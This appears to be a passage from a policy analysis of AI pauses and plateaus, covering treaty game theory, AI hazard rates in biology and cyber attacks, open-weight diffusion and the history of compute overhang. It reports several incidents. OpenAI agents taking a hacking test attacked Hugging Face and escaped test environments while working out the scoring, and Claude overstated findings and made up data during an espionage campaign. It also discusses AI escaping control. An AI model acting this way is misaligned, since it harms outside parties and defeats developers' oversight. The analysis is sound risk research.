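The value of 31.8 months is close to the end of the example's 36-month pause, when too little time remains for a cheater to overtake the leader. Plan A's pause would last 60 months, so it would need better terms than any in the table. Cheaper inspections and matched safety research would both help, but limiting the growth of computing power should help most, since this growth is the only reason the response time shrinks in Gan's model.

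The payoffs are illustrative, and Gan acknowledges that there is no evidence to guide his choice of the main ones. When he replaces the game's risks with those of his own scenario, where racing carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, the leader would rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart isn't credible.

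He also counts it as a decisive loss when the follower overtakes the paused leader. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day does overtake the leader, but the leader still reaches the final level of capability first after it restarts. If only the final level mattered, the follower would gain much less by cheating. Inspections that only just deter cheating would miss it 68% of the time. They work because the follower does no better on average by cheating than by complying, which might not reassure worried military leaders.

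### When nobody has to agree

In an interview recorded in July 2026, Toby Ord said he prefers a moratorium to a pause. A pause implies that development resumes automatically, while a moratorium lasts until society decides there is a compelling case for lifting it. He hasn't settled where to draw the line, which could be a ceiling on capability, a limit on how much capability may grow each year, or a cap on the computing power used for AI that does AI research.

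He admits that a moratorium could backfire. Computing power might accumulate, and many developers might advance to just below the limit, ready to race ahead when the ban ended. But the moratorium might also get easier to maintain. Investors would stop funding the banned technology, and researchers might come to see building it as wrong, as most of them now see human cloning. If chip stockpiles became a problem, governments could restrict the few companies that make chipmaking equipment.

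A plateau holds everyone back without a treaty, so nobody would have to pay inspectors to check that rivals weren't advancing. Irving thinks fewer than ten company heads and political leaders could slow AI substantially if they agreed, but a plateau wouldn't require even that agreement.

The first developer to find a better method would end the stall for everyone, so the stall would be more like Ord's pause than his moratorium, but with no known end date. Governments would also lack the declared chips, audited data centres and inspectors that an agreement like Plan A would have created, so they might not learn of the breakthrough until the developer announced it.

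Governments that wait for progress to resume before planning could have very little time to react. For two equally advanced countries, Gan gives a formula for how quickly a secret programme could make progress that would have taken a year when a pause began. After a two-year pause, it would take 3.9 months. Extending the formula to five years gives about 16 days. That would require computing power to grow a thousandfold during the stall, which is unlikely if investors had lost faith in AI. The formula also assumes that the old method still works. Even so, the estimates show why a government shouldn't count on writing its emergency plan after progress resumes.

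Governments could use a stall to negotiate a moratorium for when it ends. No country would have to give up a lead it was about to win, and Singer thought a shrinking American lead might make the United States more willing to negotiate with China on safety. But complacency would make an agreement harder to sustain. In Gan's example, 0.9 of the 1.5 that each country gains from the agreement comes from a lower risk of catastrophe. Suppose that after some quiet years both governments believed the risk was the same 10% whether they raced or not. By his formulas, the gain would fall to 0.6, cheating would become more tempting, and the agreement would need a response time of 49 months instead of 6.9. The follower's catch-up time is only 12 months even at the start, so governments with this belief could not sustain the agreement at all.

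## How much harm present AI systems could do during a stall

During a stall, people still live with existing AI systems, so the value of the stall depends on how dangerous those systems are. The worked example assumed a hazard rate of 0.2% a year, which was a guess, and the historical record is too short to check it. No AI catastrophe has happened in the four years since ChatGPT's release, but even a hazard rate of 0.75 a year would leave about a 5% chance of four safe years (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a rate of 0.2% a year with 95% confidence would take about 1,500 safe years.

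Tests and smaller incidents are more informative. They are easier to interpret if we split the hazard rate into three factors: the number of serious attempts at mass harm per year, the chance that each attempt succeeds, and the chance that a success becomes a catastrophe instead of a disaster from which humanity recovers. An attempt can come from a person or from an AI system acting on its own. Most tests measure only the chance of success, and usually for a small part of the attempt.

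### Biology

A deliberate pandemic is probably the worst thing people could do with the help of present AI, because a pathogen spreads by itself once released. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with the laboratory work. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. They spent eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a type that isn't known to cause disease.

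The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and another 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes someone 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task.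 The 95% interval runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI makes success less likely, to 2.62.

The trial is weak evidence that AI makes no difference. The researchers planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The result is better evidence against a very large effect, at least for beginners using the models of summer 2025.

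Those models are now well behind. GPT-5, which became available only partway through the trial, scores 24 points below the best model of November 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The older models often gave participants incorrect genetic sequences, and newer models may do this less. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. But some of the obstacles had little to do with how much the models knew. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone do it.

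In other ways, the trial was easier than a real attack. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, combine the separate tasks into one project, produce enough of a dangerous pathogen to spread it, or avoid getting caught. The researchers had also simplified some of the tasks. Someone who could complete the core tasks, with or without AI, would therefore still be far from making a weapon.

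To turn an uplift (how many times more likely AI makes success) into a hazard rate, we also need the risk without AI. If that risk is *b* a year and the uplift is *u*, AI adds *b* × (*u* − 1) a year. Nobody knows *b*, so the table uses two guesses. The first two uplifts are the trial's central estimate and upper limit, and the third is for a hypothetical, much more helpful model.

| Yearly risk of a deliberate pandemic catastrophe without AI | Added by an uplift of 1.4 | Added by an uplift of 2.6 | Added by an uplift of 10 |
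|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.004% | 0.016% | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 0.04% | 0.16% | 0.9% |

With the lower guess, the uplift would have to be 21 for AI to add 0.2% a year. But the formula assumes that AI doesn't change how many people try. If AI also doubled the number of attempts, an uplift of 1.4 would add 0.018% a year instead of 0.004%. The trial also didn't measure how much AI helps skilled groups, who are more likely than beginners to cause a catastrophe and might benefit from AI more or less than beginners do.

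AI companies assess for themselves how much their models could help skilled people. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached the company's threshold for helping with known chemical and biological weapons, but not its threshold for novel ones. A known pathogen could kill millions of people, which would be a terrible disaster but probably not a catastrophe. Doctors can recognise known pathogens and already have vaccines or treatments for some of them. A new pathogen that spread easily and killed most of the people it infected would be far more likely to cause a catastrophe. If Anthropic is right, a stall at this level would leave the worst biological weapons out of most people's reach. But this is a company's judgement about its own product, and a model just below the threshold may still be some help. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial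 with models from 2026.

### Cyber attacks

AI's hacking ability is easier to test because the whole test can run on computers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines and a 32-step attack on it, from initial exploration to full takeover. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in April 2026. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

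A few weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step simulation in 2 of 10 attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) commented that defenders were losing their promised head start faster than expected. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* then reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3. The newer version also completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed. According to The Decoder, later models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly complete the first simulation's 32 steps.

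These simulated networks are easy targets because nobody defends them, they lack common security software, and the model starts with network access and faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself, but could not tell from these tests whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

The evidence is stronger for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber security in *Path to Astra* (2026), the first time it had given a model this rating. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. In tests led by experts, Astra broke through the protections of a hardened browser and, separately, took full control of a hardened operating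 system. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in cooperation with OpenAI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the elite ones. Irregular's advance predictions of difficulty were probably rough, since Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. Irregular concluded that attackers using Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

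This seems to conflict with OpenAI's rating, which is about hardened systems. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened", since they used different targets and no common standard exists. OpenAI also had a reason to be cautious about assigning the higher rating, because it requires stronger safeguards. It seems safest to conclude that Astra can break into some well-protected systems, but that nobody has shown it can break into most of them.

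Even an AI that could break into most systems would be a long way from causing a catastrophe by hacking alone. An attack would have to disable power, water or food supplies in many countries and keep them disabled long enough for huge numbers of people to die, despite engineers' efforts to restore them. Hacking seems more dangerous as one part of something worse, such as attackers stealing a model's parameters or an AI system escaping its developer's control.

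### What has already happened

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in only for a few important decisions. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, which Anthropic saw as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

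The hackers wanted information. A state could have hired people to do the same work, so AI mostly changed how many targets a small team could attack at once. In terms of the three factors, the campaign is evidence that AI increases the number of attempts. It is weaker evidence about the chance of success and provides almost no evidence about catastrophe.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was more unusual because nobody ordered it. OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, and Fortune (2026) reports that they were looking for answers in Hugging Face's data. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR investigated in August and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be working out how the test was scored. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents it counted joined the attack.

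According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and getting out of their test environments. The agents also reached systems at organisations other than Hugging Face. The attack ended on 13 July, and OpenAI took another week to work out that its agents were probably responsible, by which time Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in.

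The attack did little lasting damage. The agents were trying to do well on a test, and OpenAI could shut them down because they ran on its computers. To cause a catastrophe, AI agents would need a goal that conflicted with human survival or control, and they would have to keep running after people tried to stop them. Neither the attack nor the tests are evidence that present systems have such a goal and could also keep running. But the attack showed that agents can cooperate to break into outside systems without being told to, and that their developer may take a week to find out.

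Developers can make this behaviour less common. OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement on one test, but OpenAI later shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over similar behaviour. A stall would give developers time to find out why. It would also leave companies and the public using many older models that behave worse than the newest ones.

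### A fixed frontier can become more dangerous

The most capable models are easiest to control while only a few companies have them. Anthropic caught the espionage campaign because the attackers were using a model on its servers. Developers can't monitor open-weight models this way, because anyone can download the parameters and run the model on their own computers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that releasing a model's weights is irreversible. People can remove the safeguards and share copies that the developer can't recall.

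In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was about 8 points on its index. Bogaart and colleagues noted that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. But AISI found that the lag on cyber tasks had shrunk to four to seven months, from six to ten through most of 2025. These estimates cover different abilities and dates, so they don't really conflict.

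The gap may be longer for the most dangerous models. AISI cautioned that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will soon match the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model about to become open-weight, performed significantly below the newest frontier models. (CAISI is the American counterpart of AISI.)

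In a stall, the leading models would stop improving while other developers caught up. The followers might slow down as they got closer, like the follower in Gan's example of two rival countries, but a gap of four to seven months would probably still close in the first year or two, unless the stall came from a shortage of money that hit them too. The followers might then decide not to publish their models' parameters, or governments might forbid it. If either happened everywhere, the most capable models could stay private for much longer, but only until one company published its model or someone stole one.

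In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner explains why it is hard to keep a fixed level of AI ability out of people's hands. She says the cost of training the best model of the day keeps rising, but the cost of reaching a level that someone has already reached falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a powerful home computer a couple of years later. Governments can track the few companies able to build frontier models, but they can't track everyone with a good graphics card. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute compares AI with nuclear weapons, which depend on enriched uranium. AI has no such physical bottleneck, at least once a model is small enough to run cheaply.

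In AISI's tests, on tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28, about 45 times less. This comparison makes the cheaper model look better than it is, since it got less far than several older closed models in the 32-step attack. Prices might also fall more slowly in a stall. But even if they fell only threefold a year, compared with Epoch's estimate of 13-fold, a long run that costs $85 today would cost about 35 cents after five years.

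Low prices let attackers try more often. If each attempt on a network has a 30% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 97% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, because a failure may alert the defenders or share a cause with earlier failures. Still, an attacker with thousands of possible targets can move on to another.

Cheap computing power also makes the same model better. In AISI's simulated attacks, models got further when they could generate more text, and performance was still improving at the 100-million-token limit. Better tools can help too. AISI says its simple setup understates what models could do with stronger software around them. In biology, Hong and colleagues mention easier interfaces and connections to automated laboratory equipment, which might remove some of the manual obstacles that beginners faced. These gains could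 continue for some years without new training, but they would presumably run out eventually if the underlying model never improved.

Finally, people would keep giving AI more to do. An agent that makes a dangerous mistake once in ten million tasks will make far more of them if it performs a thousand times as many tasks. If hospitals, banks and power companies come to rely on similar models, one flaw could also affect all of them at once, which would increase the damage.

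The hazard rate is the product of these three factors, and each could rise during a stall. If the number of attempts rose tenfold, the chance of success doubled and the chance that a success became a catastrophe stayed the same, a hazard rate of 0.01% a year would rise 20-fold to 0.2%. This example is invented, but it illustrates why evidence of a low hazard rate in 2026 doesn't guarantee a low one ten years into a stall.

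### Losing control without a sudden leap

Some researchers think humanity could lose control of its future without an AI attack or escape. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to look after people, and people have less power to make them. The effects reinforce each other. For example, companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence politics, and politicians can then pass laws that make it easier to replace workers. Eventually people might be unable to reverse the process, which would count as a catastrophe even if nobody died.

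This kind of scenario involves AI that keeps improving in small steps. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A stall would break that assumption, and it is unclear how far the scenario could go with AI that needs people to check its work, supply context and do most physical jobs.

The full loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe seems unlikely with present systems. They cite a related account by the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, in which industries that can together sustain an economy without humans gradually become automated. 2026-level AI couldn't run such an economy, because it would have to mine, build, repair and farm as well as write software. As long as people remain necessary, they keep some of their bargaining power.

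A partial version could still happen. Kulveit and colleagues also cite the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who worries that machine learning will make us better at getting what we can measure, at the expense of what we care about but can't measure. Current AI is strongest at work that a computer can check. In a long stall, companies and governments might reorganise themselves around this kind of work because it would be cheap, and neglect work that is harder to check. People could also forget how to do jobs they had handed over to AI. This would probably not be a catastrophe by itself, but it could leave society less able to cope if progress resumed. Some of the harm from the stall would then appear later, as a higher step risk.

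The harm that present AI systems could do during a stall is hard to quantify, because there are no trials or incidents to count and nobody would notice a particular day on which humanity lost control. The best reason to think the hazard is low is that the strongest versions of the argument for loss of control assume abilities that AI doesn't yet have.

### What defenders can do in the meantime

Defenders can use AI too, and a stall would give them time. Toner calls the time between when a dangerous ability first appears and when it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". During this period, governments and companies know what attackers will soon be able to do, and can prepare. She suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building AI into security software, screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring disease outbreaks and stockpiling protective equipment. Many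 of these measures don't use AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly recommends reducing the harm expected from an ability at a given level of spread, because limiting who has it gets harder as more developers appear.

Toner is not confident that this will work. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, she wouldn't like our chances. A stall makes that combination much less likely. The buffer between closed and open-weight models is only four to seven months, and while capabilities keep advancing, the next threat arrives before defenders have dealt with the last one. In a stall, the buffer still ends when the models spread, but defenders can keep working on the same threats for years afterwards.

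Defenders would lose an advantage during a stall. Today they can sometimes protect themselves by using a newer model than attackers have, which Toner thinks works to some extent in some cases. Once everyone has caught up with the frontier, defenders would have no better model than attackers do. They would have to rely on their other advantages, such as being able to inspect and change their own systems.

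Defence would probably catch up best in software. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to search a test version of its own research platform for weaknesses, and found and fixed several real ones. A given model can find only a limited number of flaws in a program. If defenders removed half of the remaining ones every year, about 3% would be left after five years. While capabilities are improving, each new model finds flaws that the previous ones missed. Before releasing new software, developers could also check it with the same models that attackers use.

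Repairs don't always reach users, though. The fix for Brotli, for example, went unreleased for a long time. Hospitals, factories and water companies often run old equipment that they can't easily update, and present models are good at attacking weak systems. Defenders could therefore catch up in new software while old systems became easier to attack as AI got cheaper. This would cause serious harm during a stall, but probably not a catastrophe.

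Defence is slower in biology than in software because it has to deal with people and physical goods. Companies can copy a software patch for almost nothing, but they have to test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine while the disease spreads. A long stall would help a lot if governments used it to build up vaccine production, screening and stockpiles, which would also protect against natural pandemics. But several quiet years might persuade governments to spend less. New pathogens are the hardest case because nobody can stockpile a specific vaccine against something that doesn't exist yet. It therefore matters a great deal whether progress stops before or after models can help design new pathogens as weapons.

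During a stall, defenders against AI systems that escape control would have a fixed set of models to study and contain. Toner limits her argument to misuse by people and is much less optimistic about adapting to machines smarter than us. Those machines wouldn't exist yet in a stall, so her pessimism applies mainly to the period after progress resumes. The harder problem during a stall would be containing models that had already spread, because a developer can repair its own systems but not the copies on other people's computers.

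Defences seem least likely to catch up with a gradual loss of human control. There would be no attacker to stop or flaw to repair, and the companies and governments best able to act would be benefiting from cheaper AI in the short run. They could keep enough people trained to run power grids, courts and armies without AI, but this would cost money every year to prevent a harm that might never come, and the cost would grow as fewer people did those jobs themselves.

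## What past stalls show about how progress resumes

In the worked example, a rushed return after a stall raised the risk of the later step from 20% to 25%, enough to make the stall do more harm than good, but the 25% was a guess. How abruptly progress would resume depends on what accumulates during the stall. AI research has stalled twice before, and other technologies have stalled and recovered, so there is some historical evidence about this.

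### Where the idea of an overhang comes from

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines what would happen if the software for human-level AI came much later than the hardware. The paper starts from a popular argument that human-level AI would arrive before 2060, because computers would soon match the brain's processing power at a low price and the right software would follow within about two decades. Critics usually attacked the claim about software, because fast chips don't show anyone how to build a mind.

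Sandberg set out the reasoning in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If hardware is the limit, someone builds the first human-level AI as soon as they can afford it, on one of the largest computers of the day. That leaves little computing power for a second copy, so further progress has to wait for more hardware. If ideas are the limit, computers keep getting cheaper long after they could have run such an AI, and whoever finds the missing idea can immediately run many copies, or one very fast copy. So the transition should be fairly gradual if human-level AI arrives early and sudden if it arrives late. Sandberg found it hard to argue coherently for a late, smooth arrival.

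He thought ideas were probably the limit. Computing hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved to match. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so 10,000 people working for one year probably can't do what 1,000 people would do in ten years.

A shortage of money works more like a shortage of hardware. Developers keep training the largest models they can pay for, and little computing power sits idle. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates the resulting delay from OpenAI's forecasts of its computing budget. If spending slows as those forecasts imply, AI that succeeds half the time at month-long software tasks would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. AI has improved faster since the paper's release than it assumed, so the four-year delay is more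 informative than the dates. Leicht expects a shortage of money to end when falling costs make AI profitable enough to attract investors again.

People now use "overhang" in several senses, and *Taboo “compute overhang”* recommends defining the word or avoiding it. In *Hardware overhang*, by the research group AI Impacts, it means that there is already enough hardware to *run* many powerful systems when the software arrives. Others use it to mean that developers could quickly make their largest *training* runs much bigger. With present methods, training a model takes orders of magnitude more computing power than running it, so a developer with enough computing power to train a model can already run a great many copies. The part of Shulman and Sandberg's worry that concerns many copies therefore applies whether or not progress stalls. A stall could increase the number of copies and allow a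 much larger training run.

### Two AI winters

Prytkova and Vannuccini (2021) describe the history of AI as cycles of hype and oblivion, with gaps between advances that sometimes looked like stagnation. The AI winters were the low points of these cycles.

The first stall began in the 1970s. Programs that solved toy problems failed on realistic ones, because the number of possibilities to search rose steeply as the problems grew. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's science funders that the field had not delivered what it had promised, and they withdrew most of their support. The American defence research agency DARPA cut its funding for open-ended AI research around the same time.

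Funding returned around 1980 for expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to narrow jobs such as configuring computer orders. These were expensive to maintain and failed in situations their developers hadn't foreseen. In 1987 the market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed, partly because ordinary workstations had become as good and much cheaper. The second AI winter lasted into the 1990s.

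An overhang speeds up a restart only if the new method can use the resources that accumulated during the stall. If computing power doubled every two years, it grew about eightfold between 1974 and 1980, during the first AI winter. No explosive progress followed, because expert systems, the method that ended that winter, had little use for the extra computing power. Experts had to write the rules by hand, and faster computers didn't help them write faster.

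Neural networks eventually revived AI research. In 2012 one called AlexNet won the main image recognition competition, cutting the best error rate from about 26% the year before to about 16%. The basic technique dated from the 1980s, but it needed large collections of labelled images and fast chips. The chips came from the video game industry, and AlexNet's developers trained it in under a week on two graphics cards that anyone could buy. A large company could have afforded far more, so by then there was an overhang of unused computing power, although the field had lacked data as much as ideas.

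### How quickly people used the spare computing power

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) estimated the computing power used to train 123 milestone systems. From 1952 to 2010 it doubled every 21.3 months, growing about 1.5-fold a year. Chips improved at about the same rate, as one would expect if researchers' budgets stayed fairly steady. Only 19 of the systems date from this period, too few to show whether the AI winters affected the growth rate.

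From 2010 to 2022, training compute doubled every 5.7 months, growing 4.3-fold each year. Sevilla and colleagues saw no sudden jump between this period and the earlier one, and their results barely change if the later period starts in 2012. Compute did jump in late 2015, when large companies, starting with the Go-playing program AlphaGo, began training models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as other notable systems, presumably because they had bigger budgets. At the ordinary trend of the time, that increase would have taken about one and a half to three years.

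Companies took about three years after AlexNet to put much larger resources into its method. They would probably be quicker after a stall that began now, because they already own huge data centres and employ people who know how to use them, unless the stall had driven those people away.

The computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Companies have paid for this growth by raising their budgets, and the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. If researchers had only been using up computing power left over from the winters, growth should have slowed once they had caught up. Most of the speed of this revival therefore came from money that investors committed after they had seen results, not money saved up during the winters.

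### Other technologies

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looks for cases in which something external stopped a technology while its main input kept improving, and the technology then caught up quickly. It covers 135 entries in a technology cost database and 21 detailed case studies, several hundred graphs in all, and finds one near match.

Nobody broke the land speed record between 1939 and 1947, and it didn't rise much until 1963. In the meantime, engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers couldn't easily get these engines until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record. The record then rose extremely fast for two years, though not quite back to the old trend, and progress stopped again. AI Impacts points out that very little money went into these cars, and that someone might have fitted a jet engine sooner if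 the record had mattered more.

The search was about government bans, so AI Impacts set aside technologies that stalled for technical reasons. These are a better comparison for a plateau, and two of them recovered quickly. Optical fibre stopped improving, then returned to its old trend in a burst. Engineers had usually needed one major change between generations of fibre, but this time they needed three at once. If an AI plateau also had several causes, researchers might solve some of them without any visible gain, and all the improvement would appear when they solved the last one. Progress in particle accelerators repeatedly slowed as existing designs neared their limits and sped up after someone invented a better design.

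AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examines how often technologies make sudden leaps, using 38 trends from 21 areas, such as bridge spans and explosives. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one clear jump worth more than a century of progress at the previous rate, and ten events caused these jumps. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the true frequency is probably lower. AlexNet doesn't count as a jump of even ten years, though the comparison uses only two earlier years of competition results.

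This is less reassuring than it might seem, because the way AI Impacts measures jumps makes catch-up after a stall hard to see. It compares each new record with the level expected if the old rate had continued since the last record. If a technology stood still for ten years and then made ten years of progress overnight, the jump would count as zero. Optical fibre has no jump of more than ten years on this measure, despite its burst of progress. The speed of such bursts also matters for safety, because researchers and governments would have to keep up with them.

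Some breakthroughs changed the rate of progress, as the following table shows. The last column is the new rate divided by the old one.

| Measure | Breakthrough | Rate before | Rate after | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land speed record | First jet-powered record car, 1963 | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | 91 |
| Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | A new ceramic, 1987 | 0.41 °C a year | 5.7 °C a year | 14 |
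| Aircraft speed record | Fairey Delta 2, 1956 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | 8 |
| Computing power used to train AI | Deep learning, around 2010 | Doubled every 21.3 months | Doubled every 5.7 months | 3.7 |
| Books produced in Western Europe | Printing press | Doubled every 104 years | Doubled every 43 years | 2.4 |

These cases are a biased sample, and only the burst in the land speed record followed an obvious halt, so we can't use them to estimate how often a stall leads to a burst. But several breakthroughs sped progress up severalfold, and nothing in the table suggests AI would be an exception.

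AI Impacts suggests three reasons why overhang is rare. First, governments seldom lift a ban completely, which matters for a pause but not for a stall. Second, investors and skilled people leave a field that has lost its promise, and the people take longer to return than the money. This happened in the AI winters and could happen in a plateau. Third, an input to the stalled technology may stop improving if that technology was the main source of demand for it.

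The third reason is stronger for AI now than it was in 1987. Chips kept improving through the AI winters because people bought them for offices, homes and games. Today AI is one of the largest markets for graphics chips and the only market for some other kinds, so a long plateau could slow the chip improvements that would create the overhang.

### A modern chess program on an old computer

Chess allows a rough measurement of overhang because a program's strength has a standard score, the Elo rating, and old machines are well documented. In 2020 a researcher writing as hippke tested how well a modern program would have played on the computers of the 1990s, and described the experiment in *Measuring hardware overhang*. Hippke had the program, Stockfish 8, play 10,000 matches against slowed-down versions of itself and older programs. Hippke simulated slower hardware by limiting the number of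 positions the program could examine, and used benchmarks of old machines to match each speed to a year.

In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue, with 480 specialized chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, whose rating was about 2,850. Stockfish, a later chess program, reached that rating when limited to the speed of an ordinary 1994 desktop computer. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports that it reached about 3,000 at the speed of a typical 1997 desktop. Hippke concluded that better software was equivalent to slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or 100 to 1,000 times more computing power.

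This supports the idea that existing computers can do much more than people know how to make them do, but it doesn't show that the gain could come quickly. Programmers found these improvements one by one over about two decades, and they tested many of them on faster machines than anyone had in 1994. The experiment also kept the computer's memory fixed, which overstates what the old machines could do. A neural-network chess program needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish to reach 3,000, and some large networks wouldn't run on old machines at all. Current AI systems are large neural networks, so they may have less overhang of this kind than classical chess programs did.

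### How much a ten-year stall would store

The simplest kind of overhang comes from chips getting cheaper for a given level of performance. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. At that rate, a dollar would buy about 54 times as much after ten years (1.49¹⁰ ≈ 54). Training compute is growing fivefold a year, so at its present rate it would grow 54-fold in about two and a half years (ln 54 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 2.5).

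| Length of stall | Computing power for the same budget | Years of present growth in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 7 times | 1.2 |
| 10 years | 54 times | 2.5 |
| 20 years | 2,900 times | 5.0 |

Epoch's uncertainty range for yearly growth is 36% to 66%, which would put the ten-year figure at 22 to 159 times, or 1.9 to 3.1 years of growth. Leicht asked readers to imagine that today's language models had appeared when computing was 100 times cheaper. At the current rate, a stall would have to last about eleven and a half years for computing to become that much cheaper.

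So a year of stall builds up about a quarter of a year's normal growth in training compute, because most of that growth comes from spending. Spending on a training run grows 3.5-fold a year and compute per dollar grows 1.49-fold, so training compute grows about 5.2-fold a year. If spending stops growing, only compute per dollar keeps improving.

This also affects two earlier results. Gan assumes that a company's computing power quadruples during each year of a pause, but cheaper chips alone would multiply it by only 1.49. In his model, research after a one-year pause would then restart about 22% faster instead of twice as fast. The restart would be less abrupt, but the company would also benefit less from passing quickly through dangerous levels of capability. The earlier calculation in which five years of progress happened in one would require a twenty-year stall if cheaper chips were the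 only source of overhang.

They would not be the only source, though.

- **Existing data centres.** The table assumes that a company buys its chips after the stall, but many would already be running. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5 times a year. If companies stopped increasing their spending but went on buying chips at the same cost for five years, the total installed computing power would still grow about 15-fold, because the newer chips would be better and the stock is young. In normal use, these chips would serve customers, but a company could quickly move many of them to training.
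- **Better algorithms.** Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen 5 to 10 times a year for frontier models. Cheaper chips explain only a small part of that. These are prices for running models, and training may not have become cheaper as quickly. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that limits on computing power alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, unless they are 10 to 100 times below what developers used for frontier models in 2025. Researchers could therefore keep finding more efficient methods even if a shortage of money had caused the stall. Suppose they made training 50% more efficient each year, both in normal times and in the stall. Ten years would then store about four years of normal growth instead of two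 and a half.
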